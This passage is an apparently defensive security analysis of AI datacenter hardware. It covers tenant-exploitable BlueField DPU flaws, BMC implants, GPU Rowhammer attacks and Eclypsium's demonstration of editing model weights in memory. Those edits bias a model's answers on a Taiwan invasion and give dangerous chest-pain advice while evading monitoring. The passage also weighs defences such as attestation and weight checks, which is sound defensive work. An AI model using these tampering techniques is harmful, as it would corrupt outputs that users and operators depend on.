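A flaw in a DPU does not break the boundary between tenant and operator if only the operator's administrators can exploit it, because they already control the card. Nvidia has disclosed several other flaws in BlueField since 2024, and they differ a lot in who can exploit them.

| Flaw | Type of error | Where the attacker starts | Does the attack cross the boundary? |
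|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0106 | Mishandled privileges in host firmware | Not specified | Unclear |
| CVE-2025-23256 | Faulty authorization in the management interface | Local access | Probably, if a tenant has that access |
| CVE-2025-23299 | Out-of-bounds write in the management interface | Local user with high privileges | Not from an ordinary virtual machine, but possibly from bare metal |
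| CVE-2025-23350 and CVE-2025-23351 | Out-of-bounds write in the command interface | Tenant with a virtual share of the card | Yes |
| CVE-2026-65094 | Write-what-where in Virtio-Net | Tenant in a virtual machine | Yes |

NIST's *CVE-2024-0106 Detail* (2024) lists denial of service, data tampering and limited information disclosure as possible effects of the oldest flaw. It does not specify what access an attacker needs, so the record does not show whether a tenant could have exploited the flaw.

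CVE-2025-23256 could let someone with local access change the card's configuration, according to a notice from the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025). That person could be an operator's employee or a tenant. On bare metal, an operator should assume that a tenant can do anything a local user can.

The same problem affects the score of CVE-2025-23299. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23299* (2025) gives it 6.7, partly because the attacker must already have high privileges, and Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025122912* (2025) rates it low. Those ratings make sense for a server where only the operator's staff have such privileges. But if administrator rights on the host are enough, every bare-metal tenant meets that requirement from the start of the rental. Operators of AI factories, where bare metal is common, should not postpone a fix just because the vulnerability's score is moderate.

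The two flaws that Nvidia disclosed on July 1, 2026 are as serious as the one in Virtio-Net. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) describes how a user with access to a virtual function could write outside the intended area of the card's memory and might then run code on the card. Virtual functions are the separate devices that one card presents to tenants under SR-IOV. *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes the second flaw in the same words and also lists a score of 9.0.

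PT Security's *PT-2026-54608 · Nvidia · Connect+1* (2026) says the attacker could start in a tenant's virtual machine or container and might affect other tenants. It says there was no information about a fix, but Lutra Security lists only firmware older than certain versions as affected, which implies that those versions contain the fix.

These two flaws also affect ConnectX cards. Nvidia's Astra design relies on ConnectX-9 cards to keep tenants apart on the east-west network, and tenants send data through the same cards. The record lists firmware versions, not card models, so it doesn't show whether ConnectX-9 was vulnerable. But a flaw of this kind in a ConnectX-9 could let a tenant take over the hardware that separates it from other tenants.

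### From one card to a whole fleet

On an ordinary virtualized server, a tenant has to break out of the virtual machine and into the hypervisor to threaten other tenants. CVE-2026-65094 lets a tenant bypass the hypervisor, because the tenant's message goes directly to the DPU. An intruder who gained full control of the DPU could read or redirect the traffic of every virtual machine that uses it.

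The intruder might also be able to reach the host's memory. When virtual machines share the card through SR-IOV, Nvidia instructs operators in its guide to start the host with its IOMMU in passthrough mode. In that mode, the IOMMU can still restrict devices assigned to virtual machines, but not devices the host uses. An intruder who controls the DPU could use one of the host's devices to read or change the hypervisor's memory.

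A compromised DPU also puts other servers at risk. With Host-Based Networking, the datacenter's switches don't identify tenants, so the rest of the network relies on each DPU to label its packets correctly. An intruder who controlled a DPU could try to label packets as another tenant's and send them into that tenant's private network. To stop this, the operator would need checks outside that DPU, such as at the switches or the receiving DPUs.

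Operators usually run the same software on thousands of cards because it makes the cards easier to manage. But an attack that works on one card will probably work on all the others with the same version and settings. The attacker doesn't need to move between servers, since renting many small virtual machines will place some of them on different hosts.

### Updating the cards

A BlueField card has several layers of software, and fixing one does not fix the others. A new version of Virtio-Net, which runs on the card's Arm cores, fixes CVE-2026-65094, while CVE-2025-23350 requires new firmware for the network hardware. An operator who installed only one of these updates in July 2026 would still have had a flaw that a tenant could exploit.

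In Nvidia's guide, an administrator installs the card's operating system from the host through the RShim interface, then updates the network firmware from the card itself. In zero-trust mode, operators should block RShim on the host, so they have to update the card through its management port.

The update can also interrupt tenants. Virtio-Net supports live updates, which may avoid a restart when only that service changes. But if the operator has to restart the whole card, Nvidia says they must first restart the host or unload its Virtio-Net driver. An operator could move tenants off a virtualized server first, but moving a bare-metal training run that uses hundreds of servers at once is harder.

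Operators have good reason to update in stages, because a faulty update installed on every DPU at once could disconnect every server. But if a company has 10,000 DPUs and updates 500 a day, it will need 20 days, and half of the cards will still be vulnerable after 10. A reasonable compromise is to test the update on a small group, then start with the servers that strangers can rent.

Some operators may wait for their server's manufacturer to issue an advisory, which can take much longer. Nvidia published its bulletin on CVE-2025-23299 on October 21, 2025, according to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025). Dell first issued its own advisory, *DSA-2026-121* (2026), on March 3, 2026, so an operator who watched only Dell's advisories would have lost 133 days. Dell does not supply the updates for BlueField-2 and BlueField-3, so customers with those cards have to get them from Nvidia.

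Nvidia maintains its long-term releases for up to three years. Version 23.10 of Virtio-Net received a fix in July 2026, but if the version number refers to October 2023, its three years have since ended. Operators who still use it may not get a fix for the next flaw.

Secure boot does not protect against flaws like these, because the vulnerable software has a valid Nvidia signature. It can stop an intruder from permanently installing altered software, but not from taking over a program that is already running. Attestation is more useful, since it shows the operator which cards still have an old version. But it measures software as it loads, so a card could still pass after an intruder had changed its memory. Operators should also check that their cards reject older versions. Otherwise, someone with access to the update process could bring back the flaw by installing an old, signed version.

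### Each service adds code to trust

Operators can also run Argus, SNAP and Tower on a BlueField card. Like Virtio-Net, these services have to process data that an attacker may have written, and each moves the card further from Anderson's ideal of a small checkpoint.

Supporting services can have flaws too. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists two flaws from 2025 that could let an attacker gain extra privileges through DOCA's collectx packages, which collect measurements. Nvidia credits a researcher at ByteDance with finding one of them. An operator might add such a package to get better graphs without thinking of it as a security decision.

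Individual services also gain features. Nvidia's *Virtio-net Service Guide Release Notes* describe a new one that announces changes to virtual cards through a message broker, a program that passes messages between other programs. Virtio-Net now has built-in support for it, but the operator must install the broker separately and turn the feature on. This is sensible because operators who don't need the feature don't have to run the broker.

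Some operators also run other companies' software on their cards. Kfoury and colleagues list VMware's networking software, Juniper's virtual router and a Palo Alto Networks service that moves firewall work to the card. If programs from several companies share a DPU, a flaw in one could give an intruder access to the others.

In 2024 a team at Harvard University published S-NIC, a hardware design to address this problem. The team demonstrated attacks on commercial SmartNICs in which one program could read or alter another's data, and noted that the cards did not protect programs from the cards' own operating systems. S-NIC gives each part of the card's memory and cache a single owner, and gives each program its own share of the accelerators. It also reserves bandwidth on the card's internal connections, because small delays could otherwise leak information about one program to another.

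This separation needs extra circuitry and makes the card less flexible, since one program can't use idle memory or bandwidth reserved for another. On a card built this way, an intruder who took over Virtio-Net should not be able to read the conversations that Tower had decrypted, but could still interfere with the packets that Virtio-Net handles. S-NIC is a research design, so operators can't turn on its protection with a setting on a BlueField card.

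### Is a DPU still safer than the host?

Defenders of DPUs can reply that any software may have flaws, and that a DPU gives attackers fewer opportunities than a host. Tenants can run whatever they like on a host, but they can only send data to a limited number of interfaces on a DPU. The alternative to Virtio-Net on a DPU is often QEMU on the host, which has to interpret the same kinds of requests. A similar flaw in QEMU could put an intruder on the host, next to the hypervisor. The case for a DPU is even stronger on bare metal, because without one the operator has no control inside the server that the tenant can't reach.

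This reply is convincing about how often attacks are likely to succeed, but less convincing about how much damage a successful one would do. The DPU can still cut a compromised host off from the north-south network, but if the intruder takes over the DPU, the operator loses both the barrier and the means of responding. Argus can monitor the host from the DPU, but Nvidia offers no equivalent that monitors the DPU from somewhere safer. The intruder might also be able to falsify the DPU's logs.

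The three flaws from July 2026 also weaken the argument that a DPU has few interfaces. All three were in interfaces that tenants need for ordinary network traffic, so an operator could not have closed them without removing a service. Nvidia found the Virtio-Net flaw before anyone was known to have used it, which is encouraging. But AWS has gone further with one similar interface and proved that the code that reads the Nitro Controller's management messages has no memory-safety errors. A similar proof for Virtio-Net would rule out write-what-where errors in the code it covered.

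A DPU is still worth having, but operators should plan for a possible break-in. They can leave Virtio-Net's device emulation off on servers that don't need it, and avoid putting Tower's decrypted conversations on the same cards as services for untrusted tenants. Limits on outgoing traffic at the edge of the datacenter would still work if a card failed. Tenants can use confidential virtual machines to keep their weights and prompts from an intruder on the card.

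## Tampering with a model beneath the operating system

An intruder who controls a DPU, or another part of a server that can reach its memory, can steal a model or change it while it runs so that it gives wrong answers. On October 29, 2026, Eclypsium, which sells security monitoring for hardware and firmware, published a demonstration of such tampering on Nvidia equipment. Nvidia took part as a partner, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026).

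### From a signed file to altered weights

AI developers can sign a model so that its users can tell whether anyone has changed it. When Nvidia signs the models it distributes, it lists a hash of every file and adds one digital signature that covers the whole bundle. A server can recompute the hashes before it loads the model, and the check fails if even one weight is different.

That check covers the files, but the model answers questions from a copy in memory. Eclypsium, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), calls the difference an "integrity gap". After the check, any component with enough privileges can change the weights in host or GPU memory. It can also change the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialize it.

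*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's list of the many components with such privileges, which includes firmware, memory controllers, management processors and I/O devices. It describes the host as the easiest target. Firmware and devices are harder to break into, but an attacker who succeeds works beneath the operating system, where the host's security software can't easily detect the attack.

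The attacker doesn't have to retrain the model. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, tried a technique called Rank-One Model Editing in the lab of Stealthium, a GPU security company. A malicious Python module rewrote weights in GPU memory to corrupt the model's answers. A language model's layers multiply lists of numbers by large matrices of weights, and a rank-one edit adds a simple matrix to one of them:

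*W′* = *W* + *uv*ᵀ

Adding the matrix *uv*ᵀ to a layer's weights changes the layer's output for an input *x* by *u*(*v*ᵀ*x*). Since *v*ᵀ*x* is large for inputs that resemble *v* and close to zero for unrelated ones, a well-chosen edit can change a model's answers on one subject and leave the rest mostly unchanged. Routine quality tests may therefore not reveal it. Eclypsium's examples were also about particular subjects, though it may have used a different method.

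### What Eclypsium changed

The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026) reports in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人* that Eclypsium remotely changed a model's weights to raise the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The article also describes an altered model that advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate medical care. Eclypsium says such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing.

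Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, writes that the probability of an invasion rose considerably, but gives no figures. Neither account names the model, which matters because a small open-weight model on one GPU is probably much easier to change precisely than a secret model spread over dozens of GPUs.

According to Kalaycı, the attacker needs access to the server's DPU or BMC, and certain security settings have to be off. From the DPU, which operators install to protect themselves from the host, the attacker can read and change code and data in the machine's memory.

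Eclypsium says the tampering stayed outside "the visibility of traditional security controls". This is believable for security software on the host, because a device that writes to memory by DMA doesn't have to start a program or open a file there. Nvidia's spokesperson told reporters that strong memory-access protections block this route, which fits the condition that Kalaycı describes. The demonstration is much weaker evidence against such protections, because it shows only what an attacker can do when an operator has left them off.

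*AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026), published by CNN, was the first report of the work. According to Kalaycı, two independent hardware-security experts reviewed the work at CNN's request and found it credible. However, a review does not replicate the experiment, and Eclypsium benefits when datacenter operators worry about firmware. Eclypsium also has a business connection to Nvidia, having joined its startup programme in December 2025 (Eclypsium, 2025), but Nvidia had little to gain from exaggerating a weakness in its own platform.

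Eclypsium's demonstration altered two answers, but it warns that a subtle change could also make a model write code with weak certificate checks or choose an unsafe software package. This follows reasonably from the demonstration, but it is harder to arrange than one bad answer because the altered model would have to keep writing code that works. Eclypsium also says the problem is not unique to Nvidia. It tested only an Nvidia platform, but the claim is probably right because other makers' servers also have BMCs and devices that use DMA. Its warning that states such as China, Russia and the US could use these methods against selected users is a judgement about what governments might do.

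### Where a DPU would have helped

What a DPU could contribute depends on whether the attacker already controls it.

| Stage | Attacker controls the DPU | Attacker starts from the BMC |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the entry | Nothing, because the DPU is the entry | Little, because the BMC normally has its own network port |
| Noticing the change | Nothing reliable, because the attacker can falsify the DPU's reports | Argus might detect new code on the host, but does not check weights in GPU memory |
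| Limiting the damage | Nothing | It can restrict the server's connections and an agent's use of tools, but wrong answers look like normal traffic |

These are inferences from how the products work, not results from Eclypsium's tests.

The right-hand column is more encouraging for agents than for chatbots. If tampering causes an agent to try to send the customer database to a stranger, a rule in Sentry's gateway can refuse the request regardless of what caused it. But no network rule can determine that a patient with chest pain should go to hospital. A classifier might catch a wrong answer to that question, but it would have much more trouble with a forecast about Taiwan, because there is no agreed correct number to compare it with.

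Two Eclypsium researchers, Lyakhov and Michael, have carried out the kind of attack shown in the left-hand column. Their conference talk, *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, describes how they bypassed secure boot in UEFI, the firmware that starts an operating system, on a BlueField-3. They used the bypass to build what they call the first known DPU bootkit, malicious software that loads as the card starts, and then attacked the host from the card by DMA. An attacker would first need some access to the card, which flaws like CVE-2026-65094 could provide.

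The IOMMU is the most direct protection against a hostile DPU, but Nvidia gives conflicting advice about it. Its spokesperson relies on memory-access protections, whereas its Argus monitor requires the IOMMU to be off or in passthrough mode on bare metal. For a server that runs valuable models, giving up that protection to use Argus would be a bad trade unless the operator has strong evidence that its DPUs are sound.

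Confidential computing should also block changes from the DPU or BMC while its protections hold, but it keeps Argus out too.

### Implants in the BMC

A baseboard management controller (BMC) has to be able to control almost everything on a server so that administrators can repair the machine remotely. Nvidia's Offensive Security Research team examined BMC firmware that is common in datacenter servers, and its paper *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits.

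One flaw let an attacker run code on the BMC without logging in, and others exposed usernames and passwords. The firmware also lacked protections that have been standard on ordinary computers for years, such as loading programs at unpredictable places in memory, which made the flaws easier to exploit.

The researchers used the BMC to reach the host's operating system without a username or password for it. Secure Boot was off on that server, but turning it on would not have protected the server, because the researchers confirmed that they could turn it off from the BMC. American Megatrends (AMI), which makes the firmware, has produced fixes. Many server makers use AMI's firmware, and the fixes have to go through each of them and then each operator.

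Nvidia's team did not alter a model, but doing so would take little more work, because whoever controls the host's operating system also controls the programs that load and run the model. Eclypsium has claimed that a backdoor in the BMC of an Nvidia DGX server could let an attacker control the language models on it and their results, and Nvidia's findings make that claim plausible.

Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* describes Cloudborne, an attack the company disclosed in 2019, in which malicious code in a rented server's BMC firmware outlasted a change of tenant. The BMC keeps its firmware in its own storage, so reinstalling the operating system did not remove the code, and erasing only the drives would not remove it either.

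A tenant could therefore rent a GPU server for a day, leave an implant in its BMC and wait for a more valuable target to rent the same server. The attacker would not know who came next, but could rent many servers to improve the odds of reaching such a target. Eclypsium says a later flaw in AMI's firmware, CVE-2024-54085, let remote attackers bypass the BMC's login and received the maximum severity score of 10.

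### Bit flips in GPU memory

Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in long rows of cells. If a program reads one row often enough, it can disturb the charges in a neighbouring row and flip bits it has no permission to change. Researchers call this Rowhammer. The attack requires only a program running on the GPU, so it never has to cross the network.

The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes GPUHammer, which its researchers tested on an Nvidia RTX A6000. Flipping a single bit in a weight's exponent was enough to wreck a model. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%.

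The arithmetic explains why one bit can do so much. In a common 16-bit format, a computer stores a weight as a fraction multiplied by a power of two. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶:

0.5 × 2¹⁶ = 32,768

One enormous weight then dominates the others in its layer. This sabotage is cruder than Eclypsium's, and users would soon notice that the model had stopped working.

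In 2026, two independent teams published attacks that went from the GPU to the host. According to Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, they used bit flips on Nvidia's Ampere cards to gain control of the host's memory. Both attacks needed the IOMMU to be off, which Schneier says is the default. This is another reason Argus's requirement for bare-metal hosts is awkward.

GPUThor, also from the University of Toronto, defeats the protection that Nvidia had recommended against GPUHammer. That protection is error correction (ECC), which stores extra bits with the data. On these cards it repairs one flipped bit in a protected chunk and detects two, but can mistake three for a single error and "repair" the wrong bit. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports these results:

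| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Cards that proved vulnerable | RTX A6000, A5000, A4500 and A4000 |
| Bit flips per gigabyte with ECC off | 72,000 to 377,000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer |
| One day's attack on an A6000 with ECC on | 11 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and one that it missed |
| Furthest result | Full control of the host, on an A6000 |

For the last step, the researchers reused code from GPUBreach, another attack from 2026 that reached full control of the host.

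With ECC on, each detected error from GPUThor stops everything running on the card until someone resets it. The A6000 would have crashed about every two hours while the attacker waited for one silent error, so an operator who watches the error counters has a good chance of noticing the attack. The researchers recommend watching these counters and advise against letting different tenants share a GPU.

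All four cards are workstation models with GDDR6 memory. The large GPUs that train and run most frontier models, such as the H100 and B300, use a different type of memory called HBM, and the GPUThor results do not show that they are vulnerable. Some smaller datacenter GPUs do use GDDR6, but they should be tested separately because results may differ on cards with different memory chips and firmware.

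Full control of the host is also less useful to an attacker on bare metal, where the tenant already has it. The attack matters more when tenants share a GPU, or when a company runs strangers' code on its own machine. In those cases the DPU can't prevent the bit flips, but its network rules still apply.

### Checks before and after the model starts

Armada's *Secure and Measured Boot* describes using a BlueField-3 as the hardware root of trust for a whole server. The DPU checks the server's firmware, operating system image and network configuration before the server may join the infrastructure. This is a good defence against altered host firmware, but Lyakhov and Michael's bypass was also on a BlueField-3, so the operator needs to attest the DPU separately.

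Attestation should also cover the BMC, especially between tenants. But most attestation happens too early to catch Eclypsium's attack. Nvidia describes attestation of a confidential workload as typically a one-time event at startup. Intel acknowledges a gap in checking systems after startup and suggests filling it with IMA, a Linux feature that records hashes of files as the system uses them. IMA helps detect altered programs, but the hash of the weights file will still be correct after someone has changed the copy in memory.

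Invary, a security company, describes a framework for continuous attestation that adds regular evidence about the running system, including its kernel and processes. To detect Eclypsium's kind of tampering, an operator would also have to include the model's weights in that evidence.

Keeping the management network separate reduces the number of people who can attempt these attacks. Nvidia recommends putting BMCs on isolated networks and never exposing them to the internet. The operator should also stop one server's BMC from connecting to another's, or an implant on one BMC could spread to others through the management network. Network isolation does not help if a tenant can reach the BMC from the host, so the operator has to close that connection too.

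Checking the weights repeatedly is feasible. Suppose each GPU holds 125 gigabytes of weights and can hash 1 terabyte per second. A full check takes an eighth of a second, so one check a minute would use about 0.2% of the GPU's time. But an attacker who changed the weights for only 10 seconds and then restored them would escape detection about five times out of six.

Random samples are cheaper, and work well against large edits. If an attacker changes 100 million weights out of a trillion, or 0.01%, and the operator compares 100,000 random weights with the originals, the chance of finding at least one change is:

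1 − 0.9999^100,000 ≈ 99.995%

If the attacker changes only one weight, the chance of detecting it by sampling falls to one in 10 million. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against edits like the one Stojaczyk and Tinoco tested, but not against a single bit flip. Neither method would detect a changed system prompt unless the operator checked the prompt separately.

Deciding where to run the check is harder. An attacker who can rewrite the host's memory can also rewrite a checking program there, or make it report the original hashes. Stealthium's sensor links each program that starts on the GPU to the Python code that launched it, and the company is working on detecting changes to weights in the same way. This method is well suited to detecting an attack by a malicious Python module, but it might miss a device that changed the memory directly, because no Python code would have launched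 anything.

A separate server with its own verified copy of the model could check the answers instead. Rinberg and colleagues designed such a verifier to find stolen weights hidden in a model's responses. It should also detect altered weights when they make the model produce words that the original would not have produced. If the verifier reran 1% of answers, it would probably catch a change that affected thousands of users. It would miss a single altered answer 99% of the time, so a hospital or an intelligence agency might want every answer checked.
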